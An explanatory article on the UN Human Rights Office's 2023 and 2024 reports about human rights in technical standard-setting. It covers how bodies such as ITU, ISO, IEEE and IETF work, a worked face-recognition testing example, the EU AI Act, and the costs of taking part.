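# The UN Human Rights Office on human rights in technical standard-setting: its reports of 2023 and 2024

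## What the two UN reports say and whom they address

The Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), also called the UN Human Rights Office, is the UN department that promotes and monitors human rights. In 2023 it addressed the organisations that write technical standards for artificial intelligence, the internet, mobile networks and other digital technologies. It asked them to check their standards for harm to human rights, publish the documents they work from, and let civil society take part.

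OHCHR makes its requests in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (A/HRC/53/42), its 2023 report to the UN Human Rights Council. OHCHR's 2024 report to the Council (A/HRC/56/45) maps the work of the whole UN human rights system on digital technology and has only a few sentences on standard-setting. Anyone who has to carry out the requests, or judge whether a standards body has done so, needs the 2023 report.

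### Why a voluntary standard can bind

A technical standard is an agreed, repeatable way of doing something that engineers follow when they build products and processes, usually voluntarily. HTTP, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, 5G and the JPEG image format are standards. OHCHR points out that starting a computer and connecting it to the internet relies on hundreds of them. Standards bodies, the organisations that develop and adopt standards, typically decide by consensus.

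Market pressure is the most familiar reason firms follow standards that the law does not require. A phone maker is free to ignore Wi-Fi, but its phones would not connect to other people's routers. Some governments also make compliance with a standard compulsory, especially in safety matters, or accept it as evidence that a firm has acted lawfully.

Legislators also leave gaps in laws for standards bodies to fill. For example, Article 48 of the EU's Digital Markets Act allows European standards bodies to define how messaging apps must work with one another. OHCHR treats this as a delegation of regulatory power that raises questions of democratic legitimacy, because a technical committee instead of the state makes decisions that affect people's rights. In its view, the state still has its human rights obligations, and people need a way to challenge the result, such as judicial review.

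Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A WTO committee has set out principles for developing such standards, including transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus. OHCHR's call for open processes therefore has a precedent in trade law, though the principles do not mention human rights. Critics whom OHCHR cites also find trade law's concept of an international standard too narrow, because in effect it recognises only three international bodies (ISO, IEC and ITU) and excludes most of the bodies that write digital standards.

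Technical standards affect human rights because engineers make decisions in them that users cannot later change. OHCHR links the lack of encryption in the basic internet protocols TCP and HTTP to the rise of mass surveillance programmes. The later spread of HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, greatly improved online privacy and security.

### Who sits and votes in the standards bodies

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a specialised agency of the UN, and states are its core members. Companies, universities and other organisations can join the study groups that draft its standards, but with limited rights, and OHCHR notes that only states may vote. ITU calls its standards "recommendations", which can be confused with OHCHR's recommendations about them.

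The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country. That member may be a public or private body, and it puts forward the experts who sit on the drafting committees. A charity or small firm that wants to influence an ISO standard usually has to go through its national member, often through a mirror committee, the national committee that forms the country's position on current ISO or IEC work.

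The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a non-profit professional association whose members are neither states nor national bodies. Its standards underpin wireless communications, consumer electronics and much else, and include one on bias in algorithms.

Two internet standards bodies have processes open to the general public. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops and maintains the internet's protocols, with hosting and funding from the non-profit Internet Society. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) looks after HTML and other web standards. It is a membership organisation, but non-members can follow and contribute to its work. Both bodies make their standards available for free.

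Because of these differences, whom a reformer has to persuade depends on the organization. At ITU it is governments, at ISO and IEC it is first each country's "national member", and at the IETF it is whoever does the work. Formal openness does not determine who that will be. OHCHR found that participants across the field had overwhelmingly corporate backgrounds and came mostly from large companies in a handful of countries.

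### How two resolutions led to two reports

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, has taken up digital technology every two years since 2019. Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) traces this work back to resolution 41/11, in which the Council asked its Advisory Committee to study the opportunities and risks.

In resolution 47/23, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021), the UN Human Rights Council asked OHCHR to hold two expert consultations and report on them. One was on standard-setting and human rights. The other was on how technology companies apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the framework for corporate conduct that the Council endorsed in 2011. The Council adopted the resolution on 13 July 2021 by 44 votes to none, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining.

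OHCHR held the consultation on standards in Geneva on 15 February 2023, invited written submissions, and reported to the Council's session that June and July. The official text is dated 18 September 2023. OHCHR had submitted it after the deadline, and CADE's *Relationship between human rights and technical standards explored in report* records that an advance version came out first.

On 14 July 2023 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, without a vote. In the preamble, the Council took note "with appreciation" of the 2023 report on standards, and in paragraph 5 it requested the mapping report that OHCHR delivered in 2024. A reader who looks for "the report under resolution 53/29" will therefore find the 2024 report and miss the detailed recommendations, which are in the 2023 report under resolution 47/23. The reports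 are also easy to confuse because the two resolutions have the same title and both reports have "new and emerging digital technologies" in theirs.

On 7 July 2025 the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 59/11, again titled *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), without a vote. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises a separate OHCHR report, published on 18 June 2026, on states' obligations throughout the life of an AI system.

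### What OHCHR recommends in the 2023 report

OHCHR makes its recommendations in paragraphs 69 to 72, with one paragraph for each group it addresses. The recommendations refer repeatedly to human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm to human rights.

| Addressed to | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| States (para. 69) | Refrain from and prevent standards that could foreseeably facilitate violations; consult widely; put human rights experts in delegations; see that national standards bodies follow paragraph 70; protect rights and participation when a law delegates rules to a standards body; support civil society |
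| Standards bodies (para. 70) | Review their own effect on human rights; adopt a human rights policy and accountability mechanisms; carry out due diligence, monitor standards in use and provide remedy for harm; publish documents; lower the cost of taking part; consult affected people; publish data on who participates |
| Businesses (para. 71) | Apply due diligence to their part in standard-setting; neither propose nor support harmful standards; use their leverage to prevent harm; implement standards in the way that best respects rights |
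| Civil society (para. 72) | Build the knowledge and capacity to take part; share information about current and coming work |

OHCHR words some of its requests more strongly than others. It wants working documents, drafts, minutes, written communications and information on participants to be free and public, without qualification, but it wants finished standards published "ideally without fees". A standards body that opens its files but sells its standards therefore meets the firmer request but not the softer one. Similarly, OHCHR asks standards bodies to "put in place" due diligence, but only to "consider" screening all new projects for high risk to human rights.

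In paragraph 69(b), OHCHR also asks states to make sure that recognised national standards bodies apply everything in paragraph 70. The recommendations could therefore reach ISO and IEC through these national bodies as well. A government could act through the rules it sets for its national body, without waiting for ISO or IEC to agree a policy.

### What OHCHR says about standards in the 2024 report

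WFUNA's *Human Rights and the new and emerging digital technologies* (2026), a study guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, reprints the 2024 report for students. (Its boxes on outer space are the guide's own and have nothing to do with OHCHR's text.) Footnotes aside, standard-setting comes up in three paragraphs:

- In paragraph 12 OHCHR observes that people increasingly recognise the influence of technical standards on the digital environment and on human rights. It mentions its 2023 report and its work with standards bodies, such as ITU, on bringing human rights into their processes.
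- In paragraph 60 technical standards appear in a list of topics on which OHCHR has worked.
- In paragraph 66 OHCHR states that other forums, including those for technical standard-setting, "should include a human rights approach in their discussions and decisions". They should also take into account the recommendations of the UN human rights mechanisms.

Paragraph 66 is the only one of the three in which OHCHR asks anything of a standards body, and it appears in the findings, before the formal recommendations. In recommendation 68(e), OHCHR calls for human rights to count in every policy area relevant to digital governance. Its examples are trade, e-commerce, intellectual property, competition law, peace and security, cybercrime and cybersecurity, but not standard-setting. The closest link to the earlier work is recommendation 68(a), in which OHCHR asks states, businesses and other stakeholders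 to implement what UN human rights bodies have already recommended on digital technology. That would cover the 2023 report, though OHCHR does not name it there.

The 2024 report is mainly an inventory of the UN human rights system's work on digitalisation. OHCHR found that the Council's independent experts had discussed the subject in at least 135 of their reports, and it calls the system's total output "astounding". It concludes that gaps in protection come from a failure to implement existing obligations, not from a shortage of them. It also found that many UN bodies work on the same questions and sometimes reach conflicting results, that their documents are scattered across several databases, and that OHCHR lacks the staff to give detailed advice when a government is drafting a law or planning a large digital system.

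To fill that last gap, OHCHR proposed an advisory service on human rights in the digital space in recommendation 68(c). According to WFUNA's reprint, the service would help governments and regional organisations with policy and legislation, and advise technology companies on their responsibilities, accountability and remedy. Standards bodies are not among the named clients, although the term "stakeholders" is broad enough to include them. The other proposals include better coordination among UN experts, a single digital library and more technical expertise. In the last, 68(h), OHCHR suggests peer review modelled on the universal periodic review, in which states examine one another's human rights records.

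States debated the report on 1 and 2 July 2024. According to Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024), 53 country delegations spoke, some of them for groups of states. Qatar, for the Gulf states, agreed that the mechanisms for advising governments needed financial support. The European Union fully backed OHCHR's work, and Costa Rica called for a moratorium on spyware until safeguards were in place. China, for another group, spoke about women's role in AI governance and help for developing countries. South Korea delivered a statement for 52 countries, and Global Cities Hub's *Joint statement on digitalization of cities and human rights* shows that it was about smart cities.

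The Nordic and Baltic states saw the report as a step towards "a more coordinated and effective approach", according to the Government of Iceland's *HRC56* (2024). Britain wanted more, and its delegate welcomed further recommendations from OHCHR on concrete measures, according to the UK Government's *UN Human Rights Council 56* (2024). The Geneva Centre's summary of the two days does not mention technical standards.

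The advisory service has started. OHCHR planned to help on request in 2025 and aimed for a broader expansion in 2026, according to *Objective 3.2*, a United Nations page on the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, UN member states' 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Fundraising was still among the next steps, so the service's reach depends on how much governments and other donors give.

### What legal weight the reports have

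Neither report is legally binding. OHCHR submits its reports to the Human Rights Council, which can take note of them without adopting any of their recommendations, as it did in 2023. The Council's own resolutions do not create legal duties either. In the preamble to resolution 53/29, where states set out their reasons, the Council acknowledged the importance of a human rights perspective in standards bodies and of transparent, open and inclusive processes, but none of the numbered paragraphs contains a request to a standards body. The UN General Assembly also only took note of the 2023 report, in its resolution 78/213.

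Some of OHCHR's recommendations, however, restate law that already binds states. A state that has joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect privacy and free expression wherever it acts, including in an ITU study group. OHCHR therefore concludes that states must not propose or support a standard likely to lead to arbitrary interference with privacy, and must disregard any standard incompatible with human rights law. A state that has joined the covenant may dispute this interpretation, but the covenant still binds it.

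The legal basis is weaker for companies. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and due diligence becomes a legal duty only where a state makes it one, which OHCHR argues states should do.

The argument is most open to challenge when it is applied to standards bodies themselves. OHCHR holds that their responsibilities come directly from the Guiding Principles because they "act as businesses". That description fits an industry consortium well enough, but it is harder to apply to a professional association or an open forum like the IETF. Such a body could accept the Guiding Principles as a model while denying that they cover it. For ITU, OHCHR relies instead on the obligations of the member states and on the place of human rights among the UN's purposes.

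Reports without legal force can still influence law. In the 2024 report, as reprinted by WFUNA, OHCHR observes that courts and lawmakers use the work of UN human rights experts and of the High Commissioner. It gives as an example the European Court of Human Rights' February 2024 judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case about access to encrypted messages.

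## Checking a standard for harm to human rights

### Who has to do the checking

States have the heaviest duties because human rights treaties bind them directly. OHCHR wants their delegates in standards committees to check drafts for conflicts with the state's obligations, oppose harmful proposals, and promote human rights in good faith. At home, a government should not order companies to apply a standard that undermines rights, and it keeps its obligations when it lets a standards body set rules.

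Under the Guiding Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm linked to its products through business partners, even if it did not contribute to that harm. OHCHR applies this to standards work, relying partly on the commentary to Guiding Principle 16, which covers companies' attempts to influence public policy. A firm that writes a tracking feature into a draft standard could therefore contribute to the surveillance that follows.

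OHCHR extends the same responsibility to standards bodies, but for ITU it relies on the duties of the member states, which it says must reach consensus before ITU can adopt a standard. OHCHR adds that ITU recognised "the overarching pre-eminence of human rights" in its strategic plan for 2020–2023, and that the Vienna Declaration treats human rights as a priority for the UN, including its specialised agencies.

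This is a good argument for a duty to object. If adoption needs consensus, any government can hold up a harmful standard, and none can use being outvoted as an excuse. The argument gives less support to a duty to investigate. ITU has 194 member states, and their separate duties to avoid harm do not oblige any one office to screen projects or carry out assessments. Their treaty duties also differ. China, for example, has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not ratified it. A decision by ITU's members will probably be needed to make it run checks, and by 2023 only 54 of them had called for a human rights-based approach to standard-setting.

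### How engineering choices affect rights

The internet's basic protocols are OHCHR's best evidence that human rights have a place in standard-setting. Some standards bodies and participants disagree, arguing that standards are not political.

The domain name system (DNS) translates a web address into the number that computers use to find a site. Nearly every visit to a website starts with this lookup, so the system is a convenient place to block access. A government can order internet providers to give a false answer, or none, for a site it dislikes.

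OHCHR traces several harms besides mass surveillance to the lack of encryption in DNS, TCP and HTTP. Interception threatens free expression when authorities use it to identify dissidents. It can lead to an unfair trial and imprisonment when courts accept unlawfully gathered messages as evidence. A stalker can also use it to find and threaten a victim.

Law enforcement agencies object that the later move to encryption makes crime harder to investigate. A human rights check would bring out this disagreement while the design could still be changed, though it would not settle it.

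OHCHR also warns against newer proposals to give devices permanent identifiers and to add information about content to the headers of data packets, because both would make it easier to track people and cut off particular devices. Standards can protect rights too. In 2015 the IETF introduced error code 451, which tells users that a page is unavailable for legal reasons, so they know there is a legal decision to challenge.

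Participants in a July 2025 workshop also rejected the idea that standards are neutral, according to OHCHR and GNI's *Private sector leadership in human rights-aligned standard-setting* (2025). GNI, the Global Network Initiative, brings together technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. The argument that standards are neutral still has some force for particular standards. A standard for the dimensions of a plug, for example, probably needs only a brief check for harm to human rights, which is a reason to screen projects before assessing them in full.

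### The procedure, step by step

OHCHR's recommendations can be arranged as a sequence of steps, though OHCHR does not set them out as a single numbered procedure. In 2023 it found that few if any standards bodies had a human rights policy, and that none systematically monitored the effects of its own standards.

The work starts with a policy commitment, in which the standards body states what it expects of its staff, members and participants. It can commit to all internationally recognised rights or only those closest to its work. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a standard for attaching records of origin and editing to images and other media, chose a limited set. A short list is easier for engineers to use but may omit a right that later proves important. The commitment achieves little unless the body also changes its rules of procedure, because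 otherwise a committee chair has no basis for delaying a draft on human rights grounds.

Screening separates high-risk projects from routine ones. The standards body can have human rights specialists read every proposal, or ask proposers to fill in a questionnaire. The questionnaire takes less work, but proposers have an interest in reporting no risk and may not recognise one. OHCHR points to W3C, which reviews privacy, security and accessibility across its working groups and takes comments from experts and the public. Such reviews can catch problems like browser fingerprinting, in which a website combines small details about a visitor's browser and device until they identify one person. A reviewer who looked at each web standard alone might miss this problem. Drafts also change, so a single screening at the start can miss risks that appear later. Workshop participants wanted checkpoints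 before and throughout development.

For a high-risk project, the next step is a human rights impact assessment. The assessors work out whom the standard could harm, and how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Assessors need to talk to the people at risk, as well as to engineers and other experts. OHCHR recommends C2PA's "harms, misuse and abuse assessment" as a model, for both its content and how C2PA developed it. Civil society participants in C2PA set up a Threats and Harms Task Force as part of the standards process. An assessment comes too late if companies have already built products to the draft, and it misses people at risk if they can comment only by reading a long specification in English.

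The committee then has to change the draft or abandon the project. It can make a safeguard compulsory or optional, narrow the standard's scope, or add guidance for users. OHCHR gives an example from 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network specifications. Ericsson argued there for protection against IMSI catchers, devices that pose as phone masts to collect the identities of nearby phones. Optional safeguards are a common weak point because manufacturers can leave them out. Workshop participants also pointed out that a standard may fail if powerful companies refuse to implement it.

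OHCHR also wants the results of impact assessments, and the action taken on them, made public. A committee may have good reason to withhold a detail that would help an attacker. But if it publishes only a favourable conclusion, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards it rejected or why.

After adopting a standard, the standards body should monitor the effects of its use. This is difficult because the body often does not know who has implemented the standard. ISO already reviews each of its standards at least every five years, and it could add a question about harm to that review. Complaints and independent research can also provide evidence of harm. Monitoring does not work as a human rights check if reviewers ask only whether industry still finds the standard useful.

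The last step covers appeals and remedy. An appeal lets someone challenge a standards body's decision, and a remedy repairs harm done to a person. OHCHR found no standards body that lets people appeal decisions that fall short of the body's human rights commitments. It suggests a possible model, the Global Public Interest Framework of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. The framework is a toolkit for judging whether a proposal serves the public interest, so a standards body would still need a panel with the power to reopen decisions. ICANN's separate Independent Review Process is closer to an appeal. To remedy harm, a standards body can amend or withdraw a standard, but compensation will usually have to come from the company or authority that used the standard.

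All this takes time and money, and OHCHR acknowledges a widespread belief that human rights work would slow standard-setting. Some businesses also argue that it would make products more expensive. OHCHR gives no figures to rebut either claim. It suggests that companies share the work of carrying out impact assessments and contacting affected groups, and use the human rights staff many of them already employ.

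Workshop participants named eight business reasons to support rights-respecting standards:

- interoperability
- compliance with regulation
- management of human rights risks
- a level playing field
- the trust of stakeholders
- protection of the company's reputation
- less exposure to lawsuits
- an advantage over competitors

Workshop participants also said that human rights questions can reveal technical blind spots early. These are opinions rather than measurements, and they come from people who chose to attend. The workshop did not settle whether the checks cause delay or whether delay is necessarily bad. The case of the internet protocols suggests that leaving the problem for later can also have drawbacks.

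### An illustration: testing face recognition

Suppose a committee is drafting a standard for testing cameras that check passers-by against a police watchlist. The case and all its figures are imaginary. In the draft, a system passes if it wrongly flags no more than 0.1% of the people it scans.

One system wrongly flags 0.05% of people in group A and 0.5% of people in group B. The test sample is 90% group A and 10% group B, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.095%, and the system passes. The police then install it at a station where 100,000 people pass each day, half of them from each group. It wrongly flags 275 people a day, 25 from group A and 250 from group B. The police would have expected 95 based on the test result.

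The procedure could catch this as follows:

1. **Policy commitment.** The standards body has committed itself to all internationally recognised rights. Members can therefore raise discrimination and freedom of assembly as well as accuracy.
2. **Screening.** The project form includes a question about whether the authorities could use compliant products on people who have not agreed to it. The answer is yes, so the project needs a full assessment. A form that covered only the personal data held by the committee would have missed the risk.
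3. **Impact assessment.** The assessors interview people whom the police stopped after a false match, members of group B, protest organisers and police officers. The first two groups explain what an error costs them. The organisers have a different worry, which is that a more accurate system would do more to scare people away from a demonstration.
4. **Changes to the draft.** The committee requires separate results for each group and applies the 0.1% limit to each. The system now fails, because its rate for group B is five times the limit. The committee also adds a statement that passing the test does not make a particular use lawful.
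5. **Publication.** The body publishes the assessment, including the organisers' objection and the committee's reasons for continuing.
6. **Monitoring.** Two years later, reports from police forces reveal far more false alerts at night than in the tests. The committee adds tests in poor light.
7. **Appeal and remedy.** A civil liberties group appeals because the committee did not consult children's organisations, and an independent panel reopens the draft. A man whom the police wrongly detained seeks compensation from them, while the standards body uses his complaint in its next review.

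The protest organisers object to police scanning the crowd at all, so no limit on errors would resolve their objection. OHCHR acknowledges more generally, in paragraph 66 of the 2023 report, that nobody can simply "hard-code" human rights into a standard, but it says wider participation and more systematic assessment would be "an important step forward". The committee in this example can prevent a misleading test, but whether to allow the cameras is for legislators and courts to decide.

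### Standards for assessing AI systems

Two published standards resemble the kind of check that OHCHR recommends but do not provide it. One of them, IEEE 7003, sets out methods for dealing with bias in algorithms. OHCHR cited it in 2023 as P7003, its project number during drafting, and IEEE published the final version in January 2025 as IEEE 7003-2024. Developers who follow it identify the people their system affects, examine whether the data represent them, and keep a "bias profile", a record of their decisions about bias over the system's life.

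ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve, how to consider foreseeable misuse, and what to record. Because it contains guidance rather than requirements, an organisation that says it uses the standard has not necessarily met a fixed minimum.

Either standard is used to study an AI system. OHCHR wants standards bodies to examine the standard itself, because its flaws could recur in every product built to it. In the face recognition example, a manufacturer could use ISO/IEC 42005 to assess its camera while the flawed pass mark in the testing standard went unchallenged. ISO and IEC could also publish good guidance on impact assessment without ever assessing their own drafts. Readers can judge a standards body by whether it has assessed a draft and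 recorded what the committee changed as a result.

### Delegation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes these questions more pressing because it gives some technical standards legal effect. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write the details. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose another method, but must prove compliance without that presumption.

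This system has only begun to operate for AI. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first reference, to EN 18286:2026 on quality management of high-risk AI systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

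Critics object that private committees end up making political decisions. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which OHCHR cites, that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation, and they criticised the standards bodies' lack of experience with fundamental rights. The Act gives some grounds for this concern. Article 9 requires the remaining risks of a high-risk system, including risks to fundamental rights, to be "acceptable". How many false matches are acceptable, and for whom, is partly a question about equality, and engineers have no special authority to settle it.

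Legislators also have good reasons to delegate, because parliaments cannot write test methods for every product or revise them each time the technology changes. EU legislators kept some of the most important choices for themselves. Article 5 of the Act bans police use of live face recognition in public places, with limited exceptions, and no technical standard can lift that ban. The difficulty is with the requirements that legislators left vague. OHCHR does not reject delegation, but it wants a way to challenge the resulting standards and free public access to any standard that supplies the details of a law.

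The European Commission has proposed faster standard-setting with more representation for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Including more small firms would broaden industry representation, but it would not substitute for representing the people AI systems affect. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

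### What OHCHR added in June 2026

OHCHR returned to due diligence in its June 2026 report on AI and states' obligations, A/HRC/62/33. In 2023 it had described due diligence mainly as something companies and standards bodies should do. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, OHCHR now treats it as a duty of states themselves, rooted in general international law. One precedent for this duty is the Trail Smelter arbitration, over fumes from a Canadian factory that damaged land in the United States. Another is the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning ships about mines in its waters.

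The duty applies when a state knows, or ought to know, of a risk. García Salamanca explains that governments therefore cannot claim ignorance of dangers that researchers have already documented, such as algorithmic bias. The report is about AI systems, not technical standards, but by the same reasoning, a government that supported the first draft of the imaginary face recognition standard could hardly claim that it had not known about the risk of unequal error rates.

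OHCHR wants states to assess AI systems throughout their life and to require independent audits and monitoring of systems in use, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. It gives particular attention to public procurement, because governments often buy AI from private companies under rules that may contain no binding human rights requirements. Where states cannot effectively reduce the risks in areas such as policing, migration or welfare, OHCHR wants them not to deploy the system, or to prohibit that use.

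That goes further than the 2023 recommendation to screen and assess standards, because a check can lead to a ban. But García Salamanca finds little on how to enforce these duties against a state that lacks the will or technical capacity to carry them out. OHCHR recommends that states use its advisory service rather than proposing a binding compliance mechanism.

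## Opening documents and meetings to outsiders

OHCHR wants outsiders to be able to find a draft standard and object to it without waiting for an invitation. To do this, they need affordable access to meetings and access to the committee's working papers, which OHCHR requests in paragraph 70(d) of the 2023 report.

### Why the finished standard is not enough

A finished standard records what a committee decided, but not what it rejected or why. If the committee for the imaginary face recognition standard had kept its single error limit, someone who bought the published text would not learn that a member had proposed a separate limit for each group, or that a camera maker had opposed it.

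OHCHR wants drafts, minutes, participant lists and correspondence published. Drafts let outsiders comment while the committee can still change the text. Once the standard is out, even a good objection may have to wait for the next revision. Minutes record the committee's reasons, participant lists show which companies and governments had an interest, and correspondence can reveal deals made between meetings.

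OHCHR names the IETF and W3C as leaders in this kind of transparency. ITU lets anyone download most of its finished standards for free, but access to drafts, contributions and meeting reports comes with paid membership, according to ITU's *Membership categories*. ITU also restricts some of its most important political documents. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that only authorised ITU users could open the provisional Final Acts of its top conference, posted on 27 November 2026.

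Full publication may lead engineers to speak less freely on the record and move the real bargaining to private calls. Published participant lists could also endanger an activist from a country that punishes dissent, and paragraph 70(d) makes no exception for such cases. A standards body could publish everyone's affiliation and withhold a name only where there is a specific risk.

### Who takes part

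The 2023 report's figures on participation are now several years old. According to IETF data from 2021, 38.9% of people at IETF meetings came from the United States, 9.7% from China and 7.2% from Germany. Women made up 27% of participants in ITU's standardisation study groups in 2022 and 2023, and an estimated 15% at the IETF. W3C had released data on several of its representative bodies, none of which had a member from Africa or Central or South America.

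The newest IETF figures come from a survey sent to about 50,000 mailing-list addresses in December 2025. According to the IETF's snapshot of the year, 40.6% of respondents were in Europe, 35.9% in North America, 3.2% in Africa and 3.1% in Latin America. Women made up 9.3% of respondents and civil society 9.2%.

These figures are not directly comparable with OHCHR's, because the responses amounted to only about 3% of the addresses and the 38.9% refers to people at meetings. The lower figure for women therefore does not mean that women have left. According to IETF (2026), women's share of regular participants within the survey rose from 5.42% in 2024 to 9.82% in 2025.

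OHCHR took much of its evidence about barriers from submissions to its 2023 call for inputs. *The relationship between human rights and technical standard-setting processes* (2023), by the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, cited the cost of travelling to long meetings and the dominance of English, as did a group of W3C participants. The European Union and Czechia also described obstacles. Another contributor, Ayden Férdeline, complained of self-appointed gatekeepers who decide whom to treat as a legitimate participant.

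The submissions all came from interested parties. An advocacy group that asks for travel funds might receive them, and governments compete for influence over standards. OHCHR also had a view before the submissions arrived. It helped to organise IGF's *Open Forum on Technical Standard-Setting and Human Rights* (2022), and the session's announcement described standard-setting processes as often "opaque, complex, and resource-heavy".

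Some of the complaints are easy to check. ITU publishes its prices, and OHCHR notes that ITU provides interpretation for larger sessions but not for most of the detailed drafting. The complaint about gatekeepers is harder to verify, though it has some independent support. In a 2021 University of Oxford study that OHCHR cites, Corinne Cath-Speth described a culture of "rugged masculinity" at the IETF that had the effect of excluding women, people from the Global South and human rights advocates.

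### One small group and four routes

A charity with four staff that campaigns against its government's use of face recognition might want to comment on a draft AI standard. Its options depend on which organisation is writing the draft.

| Route | Who can refuse it | What it can read | Its say in the decision | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, as an associate | Its own government | Drafts and papers of one study group | Can comment, but has no vote | CHF 10,600 a year, or less at small-business rates |
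| ISO or IEC, through a mirror committee | The national standards body | Drafts sent to the committee | Helps form the national position; the national body votes | Set by each country |
| IEEE, as an individual | Usually nobody | The working group's drafts | Can earn a working-group vote by attending | Usually none to join; membership or a fee for the final ballot |
| IETF | Nobody | Drafts, minutes and mailing lists | Nobody votes; chairs judge whether there is consensus | None by email; $950 to $1,300 for a week on site |

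ITU's membership fees have not changed since 2023, when OHCHR gave a range of 1,987.50 to 31,800 Swiss francs (CHF) a year. ITU's Council has kept the main rates for 2026 and 2027. A charity is unlikely to get the lowest rate, because in the standardisation sector ITU offers it to universities and small businesses in developing countries. Small businesses in richer countries pay CHF 3,975 as associates. According to ITU's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a firm needs its government's approval to count as a small business. A full Sector Member pays CHF 31,800, or CHF 3,975 in some of the poorest countries. Sector Members can take part in final decision-making, but only governments can vote.

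The charity can still take part without joining. Iwanska (2025), in *Practical guidance to the ITU*, a handbook from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, points to free public workshops and to focus groups, which anyone with a free account can join online. Both can contribute ideas to the study groups, but neither decides what goes into a standard.

At ISO and IEC, the charity needs a seat on its country's mirror committee or a nomination as an expert. ISO recommends mirror committees "whenever possible", so there may not be one. If there is, the charity has to get its objection past the national committee and then the international one. Companies on the mirror committee may leave the objection out of the national position, and then the international committee never sees it. OHCHR therefore asks for the same openness in mirror committees as in the international bodies.

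Many IEEE working groups are open to individuals who are not IEEE members. Voting in a working group is separate from voting in the final ballot, so the charity could help write a draft and still have to pay to vote on it in the final ballot. Some projects admit organisations instead of individuals, and these require corporate membership.

In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on how website owners can tell AI developers whether they may use a site's content. The charity could join its mailing list today. Participants decide by rough consensus, which Iwanska (2025) explains in *Practical guidance to the IETF / IRTF* as agreement by a large majority after the group has addressed the minority's comments. The chairs have considerable influence because they decide when the group has reached rough consensus.

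Travel can cost more than the fees. The IETF holds three week-long meetings a year, and the cheapest full on-site pass for July 2026 was $950 before tax (IETF, 2026). IETF (2025) proposed raising the standard rate to $1,300. Assuming flights, hotel and meals cost $2,500 a trip, a year of meetings would cost 3 × ($950 + $2,500) = $10,350. ITU and ISO meetings can involve similar trips, on top of any membership fee.

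### How a government can keep a group out of ITU

OHCHR asks ITU to reconsider a rule that lets a state object to civil society groups based in its territory. When a national organisation applies, ITU forwards the form to the telecoms authority in that organisation's country and processes the application only if that authority approves it. In practice, a government can therefore block a critic without objecting, by not responding to the application.

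International and regional organisations apply directly to ITU's secretariat in Geneva and don't need any state's approval. The charity could therefore try to work through an international network. Such a network can ask the ITU Council to waive its fees, but ITU's *Exemption from payment of Membership fees for organizations of an international character* requires it to deal with telecommunications, represent non-profit members, be active in several countries, and give ITU free access to the network's meetings and documents. A human rights network might not meet the telecommunications condition.

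The other way around the rule is to join a state delegation. Iwanska considers working through a national delegation the most effective route for many groups, because governments vote and often see harmful proposals early. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* notes that joining one requires political support, so this route may suit groups that their government trusts.

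For the charity in the example, a place on the national delegation is a weak substitute for membership, because the government that can refuse its membership also chooses the delegation. Even if selected, the charity might have to support the national position and might not be allowed to speak. OHCHR calls the arrangement "untenable" when the state's aims conflict with the group's, which is when independent participation matters most.

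### What the remedies can and cannot fix

OHCHR recommends lower or waived fees, travel funds, mentoring, codes of conduct, public consultation and published data on participation. The IETF already has several of these measures, so its experience is a useful test of how well they work.

Fee waivers are the simplest way to open meetings to outsiders. The IETF gives remote participants an unlimited number and does not check whether they qualify, according to IETF's *Meeting Registration Fee Waivers*. Waivers for attending in person are limited, and the chair decides who gets them. Online attendance has become common, and 35% of the 1,902 people registered for the July 2026 meeting were remote, according to IETF (2026). But a remote waiver does not give people the chance to build support over coffee, as those in the room can.

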